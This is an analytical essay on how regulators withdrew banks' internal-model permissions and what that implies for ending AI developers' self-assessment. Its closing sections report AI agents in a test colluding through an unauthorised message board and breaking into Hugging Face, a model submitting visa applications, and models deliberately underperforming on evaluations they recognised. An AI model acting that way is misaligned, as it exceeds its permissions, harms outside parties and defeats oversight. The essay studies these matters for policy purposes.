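*The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) tries to measure the banks' influence on the Basel Committee. The Committee does not publish its members' positions, so the paper relies mainly on leaks reported by Risk.net. It codes the positions of regulators from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Japan and, for Basel III, the EU on 30 issues, and compares them with the public comments of each country's largest bank.

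| Position of the largest domestic bank | Regulator opposed the rule | Regulator did not oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed, more strongly than foreign banks | 28 | 8 |
| Opposed, about as strongly as foreign banks | 8 | 75 |
| Did not oppose | 0 | 53 |

Regulators never opposed a rule that their largest bank accepted, but in 83 of 119 cases they did not oppose a rule that the bank disliked. They sided with the bank 78 percent of the time when it objected more than its foreign rivals did, but only 10 percent of the time when banks everywhere objected equally.

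The economists found that a one-step increase in the bank's opposition, on a five-step scale, made its regulator about 30 percentage points more likely to oppose a rule, after allowing for differences between countries and between issues. On issues where the largest banks disagreed with one another, the effect was 45 points.

The output floor fits this pattern, because it threatened large European banks more than American ones. Haselmann and colleagues also quote Dombret calling output floors "a reasonable approach" in October 2015, thirteen months before he spoke against one. In between, the Committee proposed a range of 60 to 90 percent and the banks sent in their objections. He may have yielded to the banks, or he may have liked the idea of a floor until he saw how high it could be.

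The same problem affects the statistics. A rule that hurts German banks more than others may also hurt the German economy more, which would give both the banks and their regulator a reason to object. The economists judged how unequal the impact was from the banks' own comments, so they had no independent measure of the harm. They also had to count a regulator as not opposing a rule if they found no record of its position.

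Haselmann and colleagues looked at smaller banks to separate the public interest from the banks' interest. If regulators were protecting the national economy, they should listen more to small banks where these have a larger share of the market. The researchers found no sign of this. They also analysed about 1,500 speeches and found that, on issues that divided the largest banks, regulators who had worked at a large bank for more than five years followed the banks' views more closely. This suggests influence through personal ties, although people who have worked with models may also believe in them more. The researchers think large banks' influence is the most likely explanation but write that they cannot clearly separate it from the others.

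Their results on dilution are striking but rest on few cases. The Committee weakened, delayed or dropped 11 of the 30 proposals. The reported figures imply that the 11 included all eight proposals that divided the largest banks and only three of the other 22. Since the Committee decides by consensus, one determined regulator can block a rule or force a compromise. The method cannot show whether lobbying moved the floor from, say, 75 to 72.5 percent.

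### Other reasons to soften the rules

Some supervisors already wanted to keep internal models before the banks replied to the 2016 proposals. The Committee debated the restrictions for eight hours in December 2015 and four more in March 2016, according to Risk.net's *Banks to ramp up credit risk if Basel scraps internal models*. Brad Carr of the Institute of International Finance described the published plan as a compromise in which the sceptics of models had prevailed on loans to banks and large companies. Members who lost that argument in March had until December 2017 to reopen it, and would have had reason to do so even if the banks had not replied.

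Other supervisors had practical reasons to distrust models. Andrew Huszar, a former examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who supported the 2016 restrictions, told Risk.net that examiners had been "overmatched" by the models' complexity and might have only a few weeks to understand one. Supervisors therefore disagreed partly about whether they could check models well enough, and their experience of this may have differed between countries.

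Governments also had economic reasons to protect their banks. *'Don't Crunch My Credit'* (Commain, 2021) describes a choice between restraining banks' risk-taking and increasing the lending that supports growth. Howarth and Quaglia connect countries' positions on Basel III with the structure of their banking systems and with ties between banks and industry. In a country where companies borrow mainly from banks, a finance minister may fear tighter rules even without hearing from a lobbyist. Banks have this kind of influence because they are important to the economy, so counting letters and meetings doesn't measure it.

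Banks disagreed about how to regulate internal models. Haselmann and colleagues report that smaller German and French banks supported higher capital requirements for banks that used internal models, because they thought the models gave large banks an unfair advantage. So when French and German officials fought the floor in 2017, they were defending the interests of their largest banks against the stated wishes of some smaller ones. That is hard to explain as a defence of national banking in general, though officials may have cared most about the large banks' lending to companies.

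The evidence suggests that a large bank's opposition probably made its own regulator more likely to resist a rule when foreign rivals had less to lose from it. It does not show how much of any particular concession resulted from lobbying. Measuring that would require dated records of each government's position before and after it heard from its banks, but the Basel Committee publishes no minutes, and the EU's lobby register does not cover banks' conversations with national finance ministries.

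## Which modelling permissions were withdrawn, and how?

The output floor still lets banks use internal models, but regulators have withdrawn other modelling permissions completely. The clearest case is operational risk. The Basel Committee abolished banks' models for it in 2017, and several of the main banking associations did not try to save them.

### Models for fraud, fines and failed systems

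Under the simplest Basel II method, a bank's capital for operational risk was 15 percent of its average gross income over three years. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could instead build its own model under the advanced measurement approach (AMA).

Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, describe the usual method. The bank sorted its losses into up to 56 categories, one for each combination of eight business lines and seven types of event. For each category, it estimated how many losses it would suffer in a year and how large they would be. It then combined these estimates into a distribution of total annual losses and held enough capital to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. Unlike for credit risk, the bank supplied the formula as well as the estimates.

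The result depended heavily on rare, very large losses. Peters and colleagues simulated a large bank with about 1,000 losses a year, ten of them from a category with occasional huge losses. When they raised the parameter that controls the spread of those ten losses from 2.5 to 2.8, the average annual loss rose by 43 percent, from €769 million to €1.1 billion. The loss in the worst year in a thousand almost tripled, from €14.6 billion to €42 billion. Ten years of data would give the bank about 100 such losses, and an estimate of the parameter from those losses would typically be wrong by almost 0.2. Two honest banks with the same risk could therefore easily arrive at very different capital requirements.

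The financial crisis also exposed the problem publicly. The PRA's *Implementation of the Basel 3.1 standards* (2022), a consultation paper from the British supervisor, reports that some firms' losses exceeded their operational-risk capital, and that models had predicted misconduct fines poorly. A bank can learn little from its past losses about a fine for a practice that regulators have not yet punished.

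Regulators first considered repairing the operational risk models, for example by lowering the confidence level or making better use of hypothetical scenarios. A lower confidence level would have made the results less sensitive to the rarest losses, but each bank would still have had its own formula. William Coen, the Basel Committee's secretary-general, then told Risk.net that opinion had largely converged on the view "that the AMA has not worked as intended" (*Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*). The Committee's official reasons, given in *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016), were that the models were too complex and that banks' methods differed too much for anyone to compare the results.

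### What replaced them

The Committee published a replacement in March 2016, together with its proposal to abolish the models. In the final version, which the EBA's *Policy Advice on the Basel III Reforms* (2019) sets out, the requirement is the product of two numbers. The first depends on a measure of the bank's income called the business indicator. It is 12 percent of the first €1 billion, 15 percent of the next €29 billion and 18 percent of anything above that. The second is a multiplier that depends on the bank's average annual losses over ten years:

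multiplier = ln[ e − 1 + (15 × average annual losses ÷ first number)^0.8 ]

For a bank with a business indicator of €10 billion, the first number is €1.47 billion.

| Average annual losses | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| €50 million | 0.83 | €1.23 billion |
| €98 million | 1.00 | €1.47 billion |
| €200 million | 1.25 | €1.84 billion |

The logarithm dampens the effect of losses, so a bank that loses twice as much needs only about 25 percent more capital. A bank with no losses at all would still need capital equal to 54 percent of the first number.

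Countries may ignore past losses by setting the multiplier to 1 for every bank. The EBA advised the EU against this. Its data contained ten cases in which a bank's losses in a single year exceeded its operational-risk capital under the old methods. There were also ten under the new formula without the multiplier, but three with it. According to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*, the EU set the multiplier to 1 anyway, as did Australia and the United Kingdom, while Canada, Switzerland and Singapore count past losses. The PRA's reason is that one rare, huge loss does little to predict the next one.

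### Why banks let the models go

Three American banks' associations, The Clearing House, SIFMA and the Financial Services Roundtable (2016), wrote that they shared the Committee's view that experience had revealed significant problems with the AMA. According to *ABA offers revisions to Basel Committee's operational risk framework proposal* (Carter, 2016), the American Bankers Association supported a simpler, standardised calculation but wanted changes to the method. Two global associations, IIF and GFMA (2016), supported the aim of improving the rules but objected to the effect on capital.

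The models' main defenders were specialists. In Risk.net's *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk*, practitioners called the proposal a "tantrum-like reaction". Peters and colleagues wanted regulators to standardise the models instead of abolishing them. In their simulations, a large bank's capital requirement under the proposed formula could more than double from one year to the next even though its risk had not changed.

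The models saved banks little capital, so the associations had little reason to defend them. The EBA calculated that operational-risk RWA would rise by only 0.2 percent across the EU if every bank using the AMA switched to the simple 15 percent method. RWA would rise noticeably at mid-sized banks but fall at the globally important ones, most of which used the AMA. At the American banks that use the models, they produce almost twice as much RWA as the method regulators proposed in 2026.

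The new formula could have cost banks much more than the loss of their models. An industry survey found that the March 2016 version could raise operational-risk capital by 75 percent, according to *Revised SMA could allow banks to ignore past op risk losses*. Its highest rate on income was 29 percent, compared with 18 percent in the final version. For a bank with a business indicator of €35 billion, the starting figure in the calculation fell from about €7.8 billion to €5.4 billion, assuming both versions measure income the same way.

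The EBA estimated that even the final formula would have raised EU banks' operational-risk risk-weighted assets by 37 percent. The multiplier accounted for about 20 percentage points of this, so the EU removed more than half of the increase by ignoring past losses. *Basel III heralds 41% op risk jump for EU banks* reports later EBA data in which the largest increase, almost 88 percent, was at globally important banks that did not use the AMA. Banks thus gave up the models fairly easily, and the standard that replaced them became considerably softer before it took effect.

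### An uncontested withdrawal still took years

The Committee originally required countries to adopt the new approach by January 2022 (BIS, *Operational risk standardised approach*, 2019). Australia and Canada did so in 2023, Singapore in 2024, and the EU and Switzerland in January 2025. British banks may use the old models until the end of December 2026, and the United States has still not finished its rule. Withdrawal therefore took almost seven years from the first proposal in the fastest countries and will have taken almost eleven in the United Kingdom. Resistance to this change cannot explain most of the delay, because the new formula was part of the same package as the output floor and most governments adopted the two together.

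Banks also kept the models, and Risk.net's *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reports that they would reuse them for Pillar 2. When the PRA sets these bank-specific requirements, it considers the firm's own forecasts and scenarios, past losses and the judgement of PRA supervisors. The bank's estimate now informs the supervisor's decision but no longer determines the requirement by itself.

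The Committee also abolished models for CVA risk, which arises from derivatives contracts. *New constraints threaten the future of internal model approaches*, a 2016 note by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, explains that the Committee expected safer trading arrangements to reduce this risk, so that complex models were no longer worthwhile. The consultancy complained that banks had already spent heavily on the models and that the Committee had proposed a modelling option as recently as July 2015. In 2022, the PRA proposed removing these models.

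### Restricting a single bank's model

A supervisor can act against one bank without abolishing the modelling permission for all banks. In the euro area, the ECB can impose a "limitation", which restricts where a bank may use a model or changes the model's results. If the bank does not comply, the ECB may revoke its permission to use the model.

*Severity over quantity*, an ECB working paper by Beyer and Kund, describes how the ECB inspects banks' models. An inspection usually starts because the bank wants approval for a new model or a major change to an old one. Inspectors visit the bank and rate each deficiency from F1, the least severe, to F4. If a serious deficiency suggests that the model understates risk, the ECB can order the bank to increase its estimates. Suppose a bank estimates a default probability of 0.5 percent for the €200,000 mortgage from the first section, and the ECB makes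 it use 0.7 percent. The risk weight rises from 15.6 to 19.7 percent, so the bank needs about a quarter more capital for the loan.

The ECB has used this power often. Beyer and Kund count 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 that ended in a limitation. Together, these limitations required banks to hold tens of billions of euros in additional capital, while all the ECB's fines to the end of 2020 came to €44.3 million. A bank keeps its capital but loses a fine, so the two sums are not directly comparable. But if capital costs ten cents per euro a year more than deposits, €10 billion of additional capital costs banks an extra €1 billion a year, more than twenty times the total of the fines.

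Many of the limitations came from TRIM, the ECB's review of internal models. *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports that 74 percent of the review's 253 decisions contained at least one limitation. Inspectors were particularly strict about estimates of loss given default for loans that rarely default. The Basel Committee had also decided to stop some banks from making these estimates.

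The ECB normally responds by restricting permissions, though it is less clear how often it has revoked one outright. Risk.net's *A third of eurozone banks fall short on IRB model standards* reports that 21 of 65 banks did not comply with the rules for credit models in the first phase of TRIM. The ECB still let banks keep using their models.

Revoking permission to use a model would often be out of proportion to the fault. A bank that loses a mortgage model may suddenly need twice as much capital for the same loans, which could force it to cut lending. A limitation can match the size of the error, and it normally stays in force until the ECB confirms in writing that the bank has fixed the problem. Delay therefore costs the bank money, whereas the bank benefits from delay under the EU's temporary reliefs from the output floor.

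The disadvantage is that supervisors have to find each error themselves. More than 40 percent of the corrections that TRIM required had deadlines of 12 to 18 months, and about a third had longer ones.

### Permission desk by desk

For trading risk, the Basel Committee made part of the decision automatic. Under its revised rules, a supervisor approves a bank's model for individual trading desks, such as the one that trades government bonds. Each desk must then keep passing two tests based on about 250 trading days of results.

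The first test, back-testing, counts the days on which the desk loses more than its model predicted. Losses should exceed the model's 99 percent level on two or three days a year and its 97.5 percent level on about six. If they exceed the 99 percent level on more than 12 days, or the 97.5 percent level on more than 30, the desk must use the standardised approach. An accurate model would almost never fail by chance in an ordinary year, so these limits catch only serious errors or a sudden change in markets.

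The second test, profit-and-loss attribution, checks whether the model covers the risks the desk takes. Each day the bank calculates the desk's profit or loss twice, once with the full system it uses to value its trades and once with the simpler set of prices and rates in its risk model. If the model omits something important, the two series diverge. A desk loses permission to use the model if the rank correlation between the series falls below 0.7, or if the largest gap between their cumulative distributions exceeds 0.12. A desk with slightly better results keeps the model but faces a capital surcharge. The test can be unfair to a well-hedged desk, because its remaining profits and losses consist largely of small pricing differences.

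A trading desk that fails the tests can use its model again once it passes. No official has to accuse the bank of anything or persuade a minister to act. The tests are possible because trading, unlike lending to large companies, produces a result every day.

So far there have been few permissions for the tests to remove, because few banks want one. The European Commission's staff reported in July 2026 that "only few banks" had asked for approval to use trading models. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the new rules, chose the standardised approach. To use a model, a bank must collect prices for every risk it includes, run both tests on each desk and accept that a desk's capital requirement may jump after a bad year. The output floor can also cancel the model's capital saving, as an earlier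 example showed.

Regulators can therefore reduce the use of a permission by making it expensive to keep. Each bank decides for itself whether the permission is still worth the expense, so the industry has no single decision to fight. But regulators can come to see the lack of applicants as a fault in the rules. The Commission's staff call it "an issue", partly because banks that use their own models don't all react to the same standardised weights.

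The rules are now becoming easier. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body, found that the American proposal of 2026 would reduce the capital impact of the modelling rules by 59 percent (Bautzer, 2026, *US regulators cut FRTB's IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*). *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that the EU's temporary relief of June 2026 did little to encourage the use of models. Risk managers expect only a small increase in the use of models even from further reforms along American lines (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). Banks that have gone without a permission may not rebuild the systems they need to use it.

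### Sweden's minimum for mortgages

Sweden let banks keep their mortgage models but limited the models' effect on capital requirements. Finansinspektionen, the Swedish supervisor, set a minimum average risk weight of 15 percent for Swedish mortgages in 2013 and raised it to 25 percent in 2014. It argued that years of low losses were a poor guide to losses in a severe housing slump, and that a crisis would cost society more than it cost the banks. Neither argument required it to show that the models were wrong about past defaults.

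Sweden's 25 percent minimum weight would raise the capital requirement by 60 percent for a bank that owned only mortgages with a modelled weight of 15.6 percent. This is stricter than the full output floor, which would raise the weight to 21.75 percent in the earlier example. The Swedish minimum is also harder to avoid, because it applies to mortgages alone.

Finansinspektionen first imposed the minimum through Pillar 2, so it needed no new law. At the end of 2018, after the large bank Nordea moved its headquarters to Finland, the regulator switched to an EU procedure that lets countries tighten capital rules to protect financial stability. Other countries can apply such a measure to their own banks' lending in Sweden. Sweden has to renew the measure periodically and has done so more than once. The Netherlands used the same procedure in 2022 to set minimum weights of 12 percent for the part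 of a mortgage below 55 percent of the home's value and 45 percent for the rest. A loan for 70 percent of the home's value therefore has a minimum weight of about 19 percent.

### Banks that want to go back

Some banks give up credit models by choice. In the EU they normally need permission to do so and must show that the aim is not to reduce their capital requirement. Otherwise a bank could keep only the models that give lower figures than the standardised approach. CRR3 created a three-year window, until July 2027, in which banks can return to the standardised approach more easily. In 2021 the ECB predicted that banks would simplify their collections of models as the new rules approached, and the Dutch bank ABN AMRO has since moved several loan portfolios to simpler methods.

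The output floor gives banks another reason to return to the standardised approach. If the Basel Committee's example bank gave up its model for asset class B, its risk-weighted assets for that class would rise from 5 to 32, and its total before the floor would rise from 76 to 103. Because the full floor already requires 101.5, the bank would lose very little capital relief and would no longer have to maintain the model. Giving up the model for asset class A instead would raise the total to 111.

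### Seven cases compared

The table compares these withdrawals and restrictions with the American plan to end credit models and with the output floor. It excludes voluntary returns because no regulator forced them.

| Case | Replacement ready? | Capital at stake | Who gained from the permission | Visible failure? | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational-risk models | Yes | Little | Some mid-sized banks | Yes, large fines | New rules | Abolished |
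| CVA models | Yes | Little | Banks with large derivatives businesses | Not clearly | New rules | Abolished |
| American credit models | Yes, already in use | Almost none | Nine banks at most | Not clearly | New rules | Still a proposal |
| Limitations on single models | Not needed | Large in total | One bank at a time | To inspectors | Supervisor's decision | Frequent |
| Trading-desk tests | Yes | Varies by desk | Few banks | Yes, in daily results | Automatic | Few desks to test |
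| Swedish mortgage minimum | Yes | Large | A few large banks | No | Supervisor's decision, then renewals | In force |
| Output floor | Yes | Large | Large banks in many countries | Only in statistics | New rules in each country | Delayed and softened |

Having a replacement ready does not explain why some reforms succeeded and others failed, since the output floor had one too. A replacement may still be necessary, because a regulator cannot abolish a bank's calculation without another way to set the capital requirement.

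The amount of capital at stake fits the results better. The two complete abolitions cost banks little compared with the other methods available, and the change that met the most resistance was the one that threatened many large banks with a sharp increase in capital. The 2017 credit rules fit the same pattern, since they abolished models completely only for equities, and banks held few equities.

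Sweden and the ECB are exceptions, because both imposed large increases in capital requirements. Each could act under existing powers, against a limited number of banks, without a parliamentary vote. The number of banks affected seems to matter less than whether they can persuade a government to intervene. Visible failures helped to discredit the operational-risk models, but the Swedish minimum succeeded without any.

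The automatic trigger remains largely untested. The tests require no political decision, but the EU's decision to soften its trading rules before they became binding was political, and banks could influence it.

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of five features, which could occur in 32 combinations even if each were only a yes or no. The cases are also not independent, since the output floor and the abolition of operational-risk and CVA models all came from the same Committee in the same agreement. The American rule is unfinished and the desk tests have barely begun, so only five cases have a result to explain.

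## How hard would it be to withdraw self-assessment from AI developers?

Governments could probably withdraw self-assessment from AI developers more easily, legally, than from banks, but they have less to replace it with. A bank that loses permission to use an internal model uses the standardised risk weights instead. AI has no equivalent standard, and outside evaluators depend on developers for access to the systems they assess.

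A bank needs its supervisor's approval for each internal model, but an AI developer usually needs no approval to assess its own system. In much of the United States, developers assess their own models because no law gives the job to anyone else, so there is no permission to withdraw.

### What developers may judge for themselves

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The Act's *Article 43*, which the European Commission has published online, sets out who checks compliance. Developers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may assess themselves only if they have fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise they must use a "notified body", an independent organisation authorised to assess products. In the seven other listed areas, developers use a procedure called internal control,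 which involves no outsider.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The developer checks that its own quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks its design and development process.

No developer has yet had to use internal control. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect in July 2026. It postponed the requirements for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. The preamble to the official version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessment.

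Separate rules cover the largest general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and coding agents. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, summarises the developer's duties as evaluating its own model, testing it against attacks and reporting serious incidents.

American states mostly require developers to publish their safety plans. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, which explain how a developer will assess and limit severe risks. California's SB 53 has required them since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws also require developers to report serious incidents. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large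 developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. A June 2026 order invited developers to give security agencies early access to models with strong hacking abilities, but gave the government no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The companies write these standards themselves, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

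| Rules | Who assesses the system | What it would take to require outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU, listed high-risk uses except biometrics | Developer, from December 2027 | A Commission decision that Parliament and governments do not veto |
| EU, largest general-purpose models | Developer | A new EU law |
| California and New York | Developer, under a published framework | A new state law |
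| Illinois | Developer, with an annual outside audit from 2028 | Already required |
| US federal government | Developer, with voluntary audits and testing | An act of Congress |

### The Commission's power to end internal control

The first row of the table has no counterpart in the history of the output floor. Under Article 43(6), the European Commission can adopt a delegated act that moves the seven areas from internal control to assessment by a notified body. The Commission can require the full assessment or only parts of it, such as a review of the technical documentation.

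The July 2026 amendments left the Commission's power over internal control in place. Parliament or the member states' governments can block a delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. By comparison, CRR3 took more than three years to go from proposal to application. The Commission holds the power until August 2029, after which it renews automatically every five years unless Parliament or the governments object. The temporary reliefs from the output floor instead gave banks a series of dates on which to reopen the argument.

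Before withdrawing self-assessment, the Commission must consider under Article 43(6) how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity to take over. There can be little evidence on the first point before 2028, because the requirements start only in December 2027, and much of it will come from documents that developers wrote about themselves.

Capacity may be the harder condition to meet. If 2,000 systems needed assessment and 20 notified bodies could each handle 25 a year, the last developer in the queue would wait four years. Notified bodies have little reason to hire AI specialists while developers do not have to use them, so the shortage could last until the Commission withdraws self-assessment, which the shortage prevents it from doing. Biometric systems and regulated products will create some demand for assessment, though probably not in areas such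 as hiring or education.

Other parts of the July amendments limit what the Commission can do with this power. If a system falls under both the list of high-risk uses and certain product safety laws, the developer now follows the product procedure, which the Commission cannot change through Article 43(6). Manufacturers do not have to bring in an outside assessor merely because a product contains high-risk AI. Systems on the market before the requirements begin are mostly exempt until their developers significantly change the design.

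But the amendments also created part of what the EU would need to withdraw self-assessment. When a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office will, with some exceptions, supervise the system. If the system needs outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment, but a notified body carries it out on the Commission's behalf and the developer pays. The Commission can dismiss a body that does the job badly. Under the ordinary procedure, the developer chooses the notified body, which gives the body a reason to be lenient. The AI Office can also inspect premises, order access to a system and appoint independent auditors. The ECB relied on similar powers when it inspected banks' models one at a time.

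Parliament and the governments would have to pass a new law to make outside assessment of the general-purpose models themselves routine. The AI Act lists the provisions that the Commission may change by delegated act, and the list includes the threshold for counting a model as one of the largest, but not the developer's duty to evaluate it. The Commission can itself evaluate a model in some circumstances.

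### New laws in the United States

A state that wants outside assessment can follow Illinois unless Congress stops it. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from earlier in 2026, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the override.

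*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent verification organisations. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release or internal use.

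Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators would begin in about July 2028, although the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model. The 18-month wait is much shorter than the output floor's timetable, but developers may release several generations of models before the evaluators begin.

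The choice between government and private evaluators resembles the choice between bank supervisors and outside auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for federal oversight, argues that because there are only about five leading developers, the government might test their models faster and more independently than a private industry that does not exist yet. It also warns that required government testing is only as good as the agency's staff and tools. ECB supervisors needed several years to review the models of 65 banks. There are far fewer leading AI developers, but they change their models much more often.

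Supporters of private verification worry instead that AI moves too fast for fixed rules. In a collection of statements on the FRONTIER Act published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom makes this argument and says competing verifiers could keep up. But if developers choose and pay the verifiers, competition may reward the most lenient one. MONITOR and FRONTIER would avoid that problem only if the regulator chose the verifiers or punished them for bad work.

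### AI has no standardised approach

The formula that replaced banks' operational-risk models was crude, but it produced a capital requirement for every bank. A government that stopped accepting an AI developer's self-assessment would first have to decide what the new assessor should measure.

According to Brundage (2026), outsiders cannot reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate or whether their practices meet relevant standards. An auditor with enough access could check many of the claims, for example by repeating a test. To check practices, the auditor needs a standard that the developer did not write. Otherwise an audit can show that a company followed its framework but not that the framework was adequate.

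*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers mostly measure capabilities, such as how well a model finds software flaws. These measurements don't show how likely someone is to cause harm with the model, or how bad the harm would be. In banking terms, developers have some of the inputs but no agreed formula for turning them into a requirement.

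Regulators also cannot easily learn from experience, because the harms they worry about most are rare, like defaults by large companies. Suppose each of ten developers claims a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Even if the true risk is ten times higher, the chance of a decade without any catastrophe is 37 percent, assuming the risks are independent. Such a decade would therefore be weak evidence that the developers' claims were accurate, and regulators could not wait for a catastrophe to show that they were wrong.

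Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers should model the risks, independent experts should audit the models, and regulators should compare the results with limits set in advance. This would be better than the present system, in which no regulator sets such limits. But it resembles the system that regulators abandoned for operational risk, because developers would choose the method as well as produce the estimates. Touzet and colleagues do not make this comparison, which is an inference from the banking history.

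AI evaluators have one advantage over bank supervisors. They can run the same AI model through thousands of simulated tasks, whereas a supervisor cannot rerun a large company's history to see how often it defaults. Suppose a developer says its model breaks a safety rule in at most one run in 1,000. If that is true, an outside evaluator should expect at most about five violations in 5,000 independent runs, and the chance of seeing 15 or more is at most about 0.02 percent. A regulator could therefore make 15 violations an automatic trigger for outside assessment, much as a trading desk loses permission to use its internal model after too many days of losses larger than the model predicted. Mehta proposes a related trigger, in which controls tighten as soon as a model crosses a danger threshold announced in advance.

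Such tests work only if the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Mehta cites research in which models deliberately underperformed on evaluations that they recognised. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from an institute that considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, makes this one of its main objections to developers' frameworks. It argues that in mature fields the system under assessment cannot actively subvert the assessment. Bankers could choose favourable data for a mortgage model, but the mortgages did not perform differently because a supervisor was examining them. Outside evaluators face this problem too, so moving the assessment out of the company would reduce the conflict of interest but would not make the test reliable.

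Evaluators also need access to the model, which developers control. Mehta suggests multiplying each hour of testing by one weight for the tester's independence and another for their access. The access weight is 1.0 for full access to the model's internal workings and 0.2 for someone who can only send it questions. If an internal team with an independence weight of 0.5 and full access works for 1,000 hours, its work counts for 500. The same hours from an outside team with an independence weight of 1.0 would count for 200 if the team could only send questions, and 1,000 if it had full access. The weights are illustrative, but the example shows why a law that requires outside assessment also has to specify access.

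### What developers stand to lose

Banks fought hardest where a new limit would have made them find a lot of extra capital for loans they had already made. AI developers have no such capital relief to lose, and self-assessment mainly saves them time.

If a new model would bring in $5 million a day and an outside assessor needs 60 days to approve it, the delay postpones $300 million of revenue. Even a fee of several million dollars is small by comparison. An annual audit of the company's practices, as in Illinois, need not delay any release. If developers respond to costs as banks did, they will accept audits fairly easily and resist approval before release. The White House agreement fits this pattern, since six companies accepted auditors but no deadline for the results. The agreement is weak evidence, because the companies may also have hoped that a voluntary commitment would make a stricter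 law less likely.

How much a developer loses by waiting also depends on whether its rivals wait too. A developer that releases a model 60 days late may lose customers for good if its competitors release on time, but it loses much less if they all wait. This is why competition between countries could make it hard to withdraw self-assessment. AI companies sell the same models around the world, so the argument that strict rules help foreign rivals is stronger for them than for a bank that lends to local home buyers. CSIS reports that international meetings on AI have moved away from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

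However, the EU's AI rules apply to systems sold in the EU wherever the developer is based, so a French and an American developer would need the same outside assessment to sell a hiring system in Paris. Bank capital rules mostly depend on where the bank is based, so a French and an American bank can face different requirements for the same loan. The complaint that foreign rivals escape the rules persuaded several governments to postpone bank rules, but it would have less force for AI within the EU. European developers could still complain that they depend more on the European market, and foreign developers could delay their products there.

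The number of companies may also matter. Finance ministers defended the banks partly because their economies depended on bank lending. If governments come to depend on a few AI developers for economic growth or defence, those companies could have similar influence without much lobbying. The EU's high-risk systems, however, come from companies of all sizes in many industries. Small developers would find an outside assessment relatively expensive, and the July 2026 amendments already simplified some of their paperwork.

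Self-assessment should be easier to withdraw while the permissions are new. Banks had used Basel II models for about a decade when regulators agreed the output floor, and had built departments and lending strategies around them. California's law is less than a year old, and internal control in the EU has not started. If AI developers respond as banks did, the Commission would meet less resistance in 2028 than in 2035. But the evidence it must consider under Article 43(6) will improve over the same period, so it may have to either act on weaker evidence or wait and face more resistance.

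### Incidents that people can see

AI failures have already made headlines, unlike statistics on risk weights. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

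*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports another incident, in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications to the federal government, according to a State Department spokesman. The article says this prompted the first action of the White House's AI task force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the task force telling developers to report incidents. Less than two months later, the six companies accepted deadlines for hiring auditors.

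Bullock traces the shift in the administration's attitude to April 2026, before either incident, when Anthropic announced a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, so the incidents are not the only cause. At the federal level, the shift has so far produced only promises. The 2008 financial crisis was far more damaging than any AI incident to date, yet regulators did not propose the new output floor until 2014, and by then banks had prepared an alternative. If attention to AI fades as attention to the banks did, governments that want binding rules have limited time to pass them.

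### Boeing lost a permission and got part of it back

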